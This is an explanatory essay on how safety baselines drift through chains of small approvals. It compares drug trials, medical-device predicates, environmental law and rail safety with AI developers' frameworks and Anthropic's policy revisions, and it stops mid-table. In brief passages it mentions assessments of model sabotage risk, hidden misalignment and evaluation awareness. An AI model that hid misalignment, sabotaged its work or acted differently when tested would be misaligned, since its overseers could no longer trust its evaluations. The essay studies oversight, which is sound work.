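These averages describe single steps, but bio-creep happens over a series of approvals. The measured result favoured the standard treatment in 42% of the comparisons that passed. This is not a sign of decline, since chance alone would produce about half such results if the drugs were equally good. But if each approval had an independent 42% chance of being a small step down, about 7% of three-approval series would decline at every step, and the average over all trials could still be close to 1. Soonawala and colleagues recognised this possibility and said their study gave no evidence for or against bio-creep.

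### Why long chains of drugs may be rare

The best information on chains comes from *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The report covers 175 applications that companies submitted between 2002 and 2009 for drugs with new active ingredients. Of these, 43 included non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 mainly on that evidence. Twelve of the 18 were for infections, and the most common margin was 10%.

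Some of the comparators had won approval through a comparison with another active drug, so short chains existed. But FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely use the same comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior to it. Under that practice, the baseline can rise but not fall, and a new drug can be at most one margin worse than the best proven one. Feng's BAC policy guarantees the same limit for software.

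The FDA had other safeguards. In one approval, it noted that the new drug would be an unsuitable comparator in future trials. When it disagreed with the margins for the iron-removing drug Exjade and the HIV drug Reyataz, it reanalysed the trial data and concluded that both would have beaten a placebo. In 2007 and 2008 it warned that non-inferiority trials might be unable to show that drugs work for sinusitis, middle-ear infections and some cases of bronchitis. These often clear up without treatment, so researchers can't be sure how much the comparator helps.

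FDA Law Blog (2010) summarized the audit as finding no evidence of bio-creep. This finding offers limited reassurance, because GAO also explained that no one can determine whether bio-creep has occurred without a placebo group. The auditors reviewed how the FDA chose comparators and did not retest the drugs.

### How much protection the margins gave

Margins in published trials have often been too loose to prevent a decline by themselves. Tsui, Rehal and colleagues (2019), in *Most noninferiority trials were not designed to preserve active comparator treatment effects*, reviewed 162 trials from leading journals. The design of only 25 ensured that a passing treatment kept at least half of the comparator's effect. Another 101 gave no evidence that the comparator worked. In 14 trials, a treatment could have passed even if it was worse than a placebo or another historical control.

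Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, estimated how much difference the margins make. They took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated what would pass if companies submitted treatments of different quality:

| Submitted treatments that are worse than the standard | Passing treatments that are worse than the standard |
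|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The trials filter out some of the worse treatments in every row, but the quality of the treatments that pass depends mostly on the quality of those that companies submit. In the first row, gains and losses among the submitted treatments cancel out, so the average would not fall even if every treatment passed. Gladstone and Vach accepted that the real averages, which are close to zero, fit this row best. They still thought researchers should choose margins that would protect patients in the second row, because some fields of medicine may be worse than the average. In that row, the chance that a treatment passing a typical trial was worse than the standard ranged from 40% in cancer to 63% in psychiatry and diabetes.

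So drugs probably didn't get worse mainly because the candidates were good, and partly because the FDA tended to reuse comparators. An AI developer can't assume the same of its own releases. A drug company usually looks for a drug that works at least as well on the outcome the trial measures, while an AI developer mainly aims to make a model more capable, and greater capability can itself raise some risks.

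Keeping an old comparator also has a drawback. Duro, Julious and Ren (2022), in *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews*, studied 236 meta-analyses with 2,489 placebo-controlled trials. In 58.5% of the meta-analyses, the measured benefit over placebo tended to be smaller in later trials, and the latest trial's effect was about 12% smaller than the earlier trials had suggested. Whether the benefit shrank or the early trials overestimated it, a margin based on those trials will be too generous. Suppose old trials put a drug's benefit at 20 percentage points, and researchers allow a new drug to lose half of it. If the real benefit today is 17.6 points, a new drug that loses the full 10 keeps only 43% of it.

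### How the 510(k) route works

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires a company to show the FDA that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, this means showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The new device must either use the same technology for the same purpose or use new technology that doesn't raise different questions about safety. The FDA often clears a device based on laboratory tests and a description of its design, without a clinical trial.

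Congress created this route in 1976 and let companies use devices already on the market as the first predicates, though nobody had reviewed most of them for safety. Once the FDA clears a device, other companies can use it as a predicate. Each company chooses its own predicate, although *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* recommends asking the FDA early if the choice is unclear.

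On paper, the standard allows no loss of safety, which makes it stricter than a non-inferiority margin. But a reviewer comparing designs may be unable to tell whether a change will harm patients. Each device can closely resemble the one before it even when the latest has little in common with the first, just as neighbouring settings on the self-torturer's dial feel the same.

Clinical trials with wide margins do not remove the problem. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of bio-creep across generations of stents (tubes that hold arteries open) and artificial valves. Several of these trials' margins would have allowed bad outcomes to become more than one and a half times as common.

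### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Ardaugh and colleagues traced one such chain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). The implant was the ASR, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. In metal-on-metal hips, a metal ball moves inside a metal cup, while most other designs use plastic or ceramic for at least one surface. The ASR's ancestry included 95 devices. A company could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as whole ones, so it could combine features that had not appeared together in any single predecessor.

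Ardaugh and colleagues wrote in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* that many devices used as predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that some had gone out of use because of poor clinical results. The law bars the use of a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market, but a device withdrawn by its maker can still qualify. A product could therefore fail in patients and still legally serve as a baseline for later devices.

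*Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that over 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal hips, most of them between 2003 and 2010. Nearly half of the implants of one type failed within six years. DePuy recalled its ASR hip implant on 24 August 2010. The BMJ described how debris from the worn metal destroyed the soft tissue around the joint, which left some patients with long-term disabilities.

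National registries in Australia and Britain helped expose the problem by recording how often surgeons had to replace each kind of implant. This allowed every implant to be compared on the same measure, regardless of which earlier devices it was based on. In 2016 the FDA required makers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements to apply for full approval, which meant providing evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

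The case shows that a chain of comparisons can end in serious harm, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, because Ardaugh and colleagues picked an implant that had already failed. The FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), and some successful ones may have equally complicated chains of predecessors. The ASR was also not the last step of a steady decline, since many of the hips between it and the first generation worked well. The chain led to harm because it let a new design be accepted as safe on the reputation of earlier ones, without anyone testing whether it was.

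### The ancestry of AI devices

In 2023, Muehlematter and colleagues studied the predicate networks of AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, which the researchers considered a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component.

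*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. They relied on 141 main predicates, 91 of which were also AI devices. All but four of the 141 had also come through 510(k). The other four had come through De Novo, a route in which the FDA reviews a new kind of device on its own merits because no predicate exists. The FDA has therefore very rarely reviewed an AI device's immediate predecessor on its own merits, though it may have reviewed an earlier one that way.

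The generations are also short. Among the 14 predicates that more than one device used, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years. A chain that kept up that pace would pass through about seven generations in a decade.

Some devices differ from their predicates more than the phrase "substantially equivalent" suggests. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* examines devices for intensive care, 24 of which had 510(k) clearance in the US. Most differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as a new algorithm or different input data. But a few, including software that checks the position of a breathing tube, had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

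None of this shows that AI devices have become less accurate. Researchers would have to test old and new devices on the same patients to find that out. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses fatty deposits in the heart's arteries, points out that clearance does not certify that current devices give comparable results. Two programs can each be equivalent to their own predicate and still disagree about the same scan.

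### A fixed baseline for pre-agreed updates

In December 2022, Congress passed a rule on predetermined change control plans that keeps one kind of chain from forming. These plans are pre-agreed update procedures like those the FDA proposed in 2019. The rule covers all devices but matters most for AI, because developers expect to retrain their software. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* lets the FDA clear such a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

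The U.S. Code also limits which version of a device can serve as the predicate, the baseline against which the FDA judges a later device. If the earlier device has been updated under such a plan, the FDA and the company may compare the later device only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those updates.

Suppose the FDA clears a program that detects 90% of tumours, and three planned updates each lower that by one percentage point, to 87%. Suppose reviewers would also accept a rival that is two points worse than its predicate. If the rival could be compared with the updated version, it could pass while detecting only 85%. The rule prevents this drift by requiring comparison with the version originally cleared, so the rival must detect at least 88%. The statute sets no such numerical tolerance, and a good plan would probably stop an update that lost accuracy.

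Like the fixed baseline in Feng's simulations, the rule ignores improvements. If the updates had raised detection to 95%, a rival at 88% could still pass. If the company obtained a new clearance for its updated program, later devices could use that version as a predicate. The rule therefore stops drift within a plan but not from one clearance to the next. It is also too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on patients.

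### Adding up environmental effects

Environmental law has a longer history of dealing with small steps. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before they go ahead. From 1978, government-wide regulations required agencies to consider each project's cumulative impact, meaning its effect when added to past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions by anyone. Under these rules, such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. An agency planning a tenth timber sale in a valley would have to consider the mud that all ten sales would wash into the stream.

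The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider cumulative environmental effects but sets no limit on those effects. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that the law prohibits uninformed decisions but doesn't prohibit unwise ones. Agencies also had some room to let the baseline shift, because official guidance from 2005 said they could usually treat past actions as part of present conditions without listing each one. A report might therefore describe a muddy stream without saying how clear it used to be.

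The first Trump administration removed the requirement to consider cumulative effects from the National Environmental Policy Act regulations in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality announced that it would withdraw all of its regulations under the act, and the withdrawal took effect in April. The council also advised agencies that the act does not use the term "cumulative effects". Agencies must still consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of what they propose, but each one now follows its own procedures.

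The Supreme Court narrowed the review further in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage. It also told judges to defer to agencies on what a review should cover.

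There is a reasonable case for narrower reviews. Studies under the act have often run to hundreds of pages and taken years, and an agency that approves a railway has no power over oil wells. However, if every agency considers only its own project, the projects' combined effect may go unexamined.

### The salmon ruling

The Endangered Species Act sets a limit by forbidding federal agencies to take any action likely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. In a dispute over dams on the Columbia and Snake rivers, the central question was whether an agency could meet that limit by comparing each plan with conditions that were already bad.

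The dams kill many young salmon and steelhead trout on their way to the sea. In 2000, the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the proposed way of running the dams would jeopardise eight protected groups of fish unless other measures helped them. In 2004, it decided that a new ten-year plan would jeopardise none of the 13 groups protected by then. The Service cited no improvement in the state of the fish or in the effects of the dams.

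The agency had changed its method. It invented a "reference operation", a hypothetical way of running the dams that it thought was as good for fish as possible. It treated much of the dams' operation for irrigation, flood control and power as unavoidable, and so as part of the background. It then compared the real plan with this reference, and would consider how close the fish already were to extinction only if the plan was appreciably worse.

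The Ninth Circuit rejected this approach in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). It wrote that a species could be destroyed gradually as long as each step was modest enough, and called this a "slow slide into oblivion" that the act was meant to prevent. The agency had to consider whether the plan's effects and existing conditions would together jeopardize the species. It also had to consider the species' chance of recovery, since a species can survive long after recovery has become impossible.

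The court let the agency keep the present state of the river, including the existence of the dams, as its baseline and did not require a fixed one from before the dams. But where the agency had subtracted the baseline to find a marginal risk, the court told it to add the baseline back and judge the absolute risk, so that a poor baseline would weigh against allowing a new harm instead of hiding it.

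The ruling would still allow some projects on a damaged river. The judges explained that an action jeopardises a species only if it causes some new harm, so an agency may act in ways that leave the fish no worse off or improve their chances. The law firm Stoel Rives noted that the continuing effects of an existing structure seemed to belong to the baseline, which would leave that damage outside the decision.

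The Ninth Circuit later considered how much of a long programme one decision should cover. In *Wild Fish Conservancy v. Salazar* (2010), it faulted a review that covered only five years of a fish hatchery's operations, although the hatchery was likely to run for much longer. A dissenting judge objected that an agency should not have to answer for later actions that may never happen. He also warned that any continuing programme that did not immediately remedy a slow decline would now count as causing jeopardy. AI developers face the same difficulty in deciding how far a review should cover their future models.

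The dispute over the dams continued after the salmon ruling. In *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2016), a federal district court in Oregon rejected another plan for the same system, and the parties were back in court in 2025. Courts have repeatedly stopped the government from using a weak comparison to approve a plan. But the fish still need protection, and a court can't easily tell how much worse off they would be without its rulings.

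### A shared allowance for air pollution

Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has directly limited the total pollution that can be added in parts of the US where the air is cleaner than national standards require. This allowance is called an increment. The first large new polluter to submit a complete permit application after a certain date sets the area's baseline date. From then on, new pollution uses up the increment, and officials can't approve a large new source that would exceed what is left.

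For nitrogen dioxide, the increment in an ordinary area is 25 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a year. National parks and similar places have a much smaller one, of 2.5. Suppose an ordinary area has a baseline of 30, and for simplicity that every plant affects the same spot:

| Event | Pollution level | Increment left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline date | 30 | 25 |
| Plant A adds 10 | 40 | 15 |
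| Plant B adds 9 | 49 | 6 |
| Plant C applies to add 8 | Still 49, because C doesn't fit | 6 |
| An older plant cuts its pollution by 5 | 44 | 11 |
| Plant C adds 8 | 52 | 3 |

Plant C adds less pollution than either of the others, but it has to wait because only 6 units are left. If officials had compared each plant with the current pollution level and allowed it to add up to 25 units, all three would have passed without waiting. Seven plants adding 10 units each could then have raised the level from 30 to 100, the national limit, whereas the shared increment has room for only the first two.

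The national limit also applies, so if the baseline were 90, new plants could add only 10 in total, despite the increment of 25. The law combines a fixed baseline, a limit on the total change and a limit on the absolute level. It also gives polluters a reason to pay for cuts elsewhere, since a cut at an older plant makes room for a new one.

The increment does nothing about pollution from before the baseline date, and it favours whoever applies first. Many small sources use up part of it without going through the same review, so state officials have to keep track of them. The officials also rely largely on computer models, because air monitoring doesn't easily show which plant the pollution came from.

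Air in the US has become much cleaner since the 1970s, and sulphur dioxide levels have fallen by over 90% since 1980. The increments can't explain most of this improvement, because other laws forced power stations, factories and cars to cut their emissions over the same period. But the increments clearly gave officials a legal reason to refuse a plant that would push the total over the limit.

### At least as good as the last railway

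European railways have a rule that moves the baseline but tolerates no loss. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good") requires a new rail system to have a total risk no higher than that of an equivalent existing system. If *rₙ* is the risk of the *n*th system, then:

*rₙ* ≤ *rₙ*₋₁ ≤ … ≤ *r*₀

If engineers measure the risk correctly, no number of steps can make the railway more dangerous than it was under the first system. Each improvement also becomes part of the baseline for the next system.

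"Globally" means engineers add up the risks of the whole system. A driverless metro is allowed to create new dangers at the platform doors if it removes at least as much risk from drivers' mistakes. This makes innovation easier, but the people who face the new danger may not be those who benefit.

A rule of this kind can also let total harm rise if it measures risk per journey. Suppose a new system has 0.18 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and the old one had 0.20, but traffic doubles from 10 to 20 billion passenger-kilometres a year. The new system is safer for each passenger, yet expected deaths rise from 2 to 3.6 a year. The same could happen with an AI model that makes fewer errors per answer but has far more users.

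Serious train accidents are rare, so engineers mostly have to compare calculated risks. If each system were 2% more dangerous than the last, and the calculations were too rough to show it, the risk would be almost 50% higher after 20 systems. A separate EU regulation from 2013 gives some protection by requiring that the reference system has proved acceptably safe in use and still qualifies for approval today. Some of the devices in the hip implant's ancestry would have failed that test.

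### Which designs limited drift

| Regime | Baseline | Limit on the total | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug approval | Usually the same proven drug until a better one appears | About one margin below the best proven drug | No average decline in trials, but few data on chains |
| 510(k) devices | Almost any device legally on sale | None | At least one chain ended in a harmful implant |
| Pre-agreed device updates | The version cleared before the updates | Applies within each plan only | Too recent to judge |
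| Cumulative-impact review | Present conditions plus foreseeable projects | None | Much weaker since 2025 |
| Endangered species | Present conditions, added to the new harm | No jeopardy to the species | Courts rejected several plans, but the fish remain at risk |
| Air-quality increments | Pollution at the baseline date | A fixed allowance and a national ceiling | Cleaner air, mostly thanks to other laws |
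| GAMAB | An equivalent existing system | No increase in measured risk | Little evidence that isolates its effect |

The fixed baselines in this table are not clearly better than the moving ones. GAMAB and the endangered species rule both start from the present, but both can stop a long decline, because GAMAB allows no loss and the species rule requires losses to be judged in total. The 510(k) route also allows no loss in principle. It failed with the ASR because reviewers compared designs rather than results in patients, and because a poor device could remain a valid predicate.

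The evidence is strongest for drugs, where there are hundreds of randomised trials, though these measure single steps. The evidence of harm from the hip implant is good but covers only one chain. Court rulings show what agencies must do, not whether a species recovered. No one has run two versions of a regime side by side to see which drifts more, so any ranking of these designs rests partly on reasoning about how they work.

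Air-quality increments are the most direct answer to the argument about small steps, since officials must consider the combined pollution before approving a new plant. Officials can add up nitrogen dioxide from different plants because it is measured in a common unit, but there is no agreed unit for the risk from an AI model. The rule on device updates requires much less, since reviewers only have to keep the earlier version available and test new versions against it.

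## The baselines AI developers and the EU code use

AI developers have no common unit for adding up risk, so most of their written limits describe what a model can do. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, and governments in California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them. A single framework can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a moving one to decide how strong its safeguards should be.

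### Thresholds tied to a year

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical risk and 2024 as its baseline for AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each one a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

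Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Here "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but the policy sets no such date for the lower threshold.

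The time a new model saves depends on the baseline. Suppose a task takes a team 100 days with the tools of 2021, 80 with the best models of 2023, 50 with a developer's previous model and 45 with its new one. The new model saves 55 days compared with the 2021 baseline, 35 compared with the 2023 baseline and 5 compared with the previous model.

However, a fixed baseline only shows whether a model is above or below a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, and three weeks later it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5. Successive models can become steadily more dangerous between the two thresholds without any change in what the policy requires. Detecting that increase would require comparing each model with earlier ones.

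Parts of the policy have no stated baseline. Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its models will not make people "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It does not specify whether that means more likely than in 2023 or than on the day before the release.

### Twice the pace of research without AI

Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't specify a year, but its baseline is also a time before AI did much of the work. The company fears that models that speed up AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

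To see what doubling means, let *g* be the factor by which AI systems improve in a year, counting both computing power and more efficient algorithms. Let *h* be the fastest growth that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI help. Let *c* be the growth it would expect today without such help. A doubled pace fits two years of growth into one, so the threshold requires both:

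*g* ≥ *h*² and *g* ≥ *c*²

In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, which makes the baseline growth ninefold. A doubled pace would be 81-fold.

The July revision settled what happens when the two comparisons give different results. Suppose research has become harder, so that growth without AI would have fallen to threefold, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since 9 is 3². But it is no faster than it used to be, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. The company reasons that such a trend might simply continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement.

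In February 2026 Anthropic defined the baseline as AI progress from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.4 drops the years, so the company now has to judge which periods lacked significant AI help. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025. If 2025 counts towards the record pace without AI, *h* rises and the threshold becomes harder to reach.

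A small change in the baseline could have determined whether the models counted as crossing the threshold that month. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. A baseline pace 1.5% lower would have raised the result to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

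On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Waiting for tests to show faster progress would have delayed the decision until after the research behind it was over.

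### When a competitor sets the baseline

OpenAI's framework also contains a moving baseline. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own models in that area. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

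After such a change, the 2021 baseline would still classify OpenAI's model as High, but its safeguards would depend partly on what the rival did. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's stood at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. OpenAI could then go down to 5 if that added no meaningful risk. A third company with the same clause could not use OpenAI's 5 as a reason to drop to 3. Matching clauses alone therefore don't lead careful companies to keep weakening their safeguards, but every new and less careful developer can lower the minimum for all of them. OpenAI would also judge the added risk separately each time, and the clause does not require it to add up past reductions.

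In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks allowed for competitors' models in some such way. The biggest change since then is at Anthropic. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how its clause developed:

| Version of Anthropic's policy | When Anthropic could respond to a competitor |
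|---|---|
| 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was likely to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
| February 2026 | It starts from a lower level of future safeguards, and adopts stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead |

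Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate the risk. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the company's commitments to be unconditional. The 2026 version makes the conditions plain, but Anthropic now promises a lower level of protection instead of the high level it had planned. Competitors could now give it a reason to raise that level, whereas before they could give it a reason to reduce its protections.

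Version 3.4 sets out three such reasons:

- If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.
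- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold. Given what Anthropic told investors in November, the first two commitments may therefore become relevant sooner than readers expected in July. But the company accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply, because it would need evidence about every competitor and one secretive laboratory could leave it uncertain.

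### From a limit on risk to a report about it

The competitor clauses were part of a wider change in what Anthropic promised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This commitment was about absolute risk, and it implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not meet that standard. The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment.

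Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

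Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It had committed to meeting a lower security level in the future, one designed to stop governments from stealing model weights, but it replaced that commitment with a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company has released and some that only its staff use. For each kind of threat, Anthropic has to estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

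Extra rules apply when Anthropic finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high and defends its own decision partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning risk relative to what other developers' systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic must describe how its models compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

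Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports assesses all its released models together, which makes the reports the closest thing in its policy to a running total of risk. But they set no limit on that total. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could use a Risk Report to signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

The reports also contain comparisons with the recent past. If Anthropic changes its safeguards between reports, it must try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't "significantly" increase the risk, and the next report describes the new arrangements. Several small reductions in safeguards could each meet that standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives several arguments that the models it covers have no severe hidden misalignment. One rests on experience with earlier models, while others rest on direct tests and on how Anthropic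 trained the models covered.

One of Anthropic's rules handles small steps better. The company must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Several modest gains can therefore trigger an analysis together, even if none would alone. This protection weakens if Anthropic publishes a brief analysis with every release, because each analysis moves the baseline.

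### Nine versions in under three years

A developer can keep its baseline and still change the rule that uses it. Anthropic (2026) keeps earlier versions of its policy online, many with the changes marked, so outsiders can follow what happened:

| Version | Date | Some of the main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; adds a threshold for AI research |
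| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits that threshold in two; adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires security that would stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the promise about acceptable risk; introduces Risk Reports; merges the research thresholds |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold |
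| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold; requires disclosure of redactions; lets fewer staff see the full Risk Report |

Five of the eight revisions relaxed at least one requirement, five added at least one, and four did both. These counts can't show whether the policy as a whole became weaker, because they give the loss of the promise about acceptable risk the same weight as a change in who may read a report. Five of the eight revisions added or altered the threshold for AI research, making it the least stable part of the policy.

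Some revisions came soon after a requirement had become hard to meet. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy doubled the interval to six months. The company said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That may be a good reason, but a company that revises its policy to fit what it manages to do will rarely be recorded as failing to meet it.

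The clearest example concerns the lower of the two research thresholds, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Williams and Freund, who compared the old and new versions, found that the single remaining threshold matched the higher of the previous two, and that Anthropic no longer committed to making the detailed case.

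Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its decision, and the new Risk Reports cover some of the same topics. The company may have produced as much analysis as the old rule would have required. But a researcher who checks only whether each model stayed below the threshold in force at the time would find no breach, and would miss that the threshold had changed.

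### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" route

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is shared by the developers that sign it, whereas each company can rewrite its own framework. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets them do less outside testing of a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, which the code calls a safe reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each large-scale risk.

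A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- Either it was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through the code's full process of risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The developer knows enough about how the model works, what it can do and how it is protected. The code assumes this for a company's own models.
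- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then qualifies if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, and knows of no difference in design or safeguards likely to increase the risk. Its scores on a set of quick tests must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer still has to run its own tests, but for that risk it doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards.

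The conditions could let small increases in the scores add up over many models without any independent evaluator having to review them. A model that uses the route avoids outside evaluation but still goes through the developer's own risk assessment, so it could plausibly count as having completed the "full process" and become the reference for the next model. The AI Office could prevent this by reading "full process" to include outside evaluation, or by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested. US law already has a similar rule for updated medical devices.

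The exception for older models carries a different risk, because a model released before July 2025, like the devices on sale in 1976, can become a baseline without an assessment under the new rules unless someone has reasonable grounds to doubt it.

The limit on test scores should keep the most powerful new models out of such chains, since developers build those models to outperform earlier ones. The route suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. A long chain of such versions is less worrying, though it could still carry forward a weakness that the first assessment missed.

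### Sorting one system card

System cards show which comparisons a developer actually made, not just those it planned in its policies. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. The table sorts some of the main safety results from its card, as reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Zinner and cheema, 2026).

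| Result for Mythos 5.2 | What Anthropic compared it with | Baseline |
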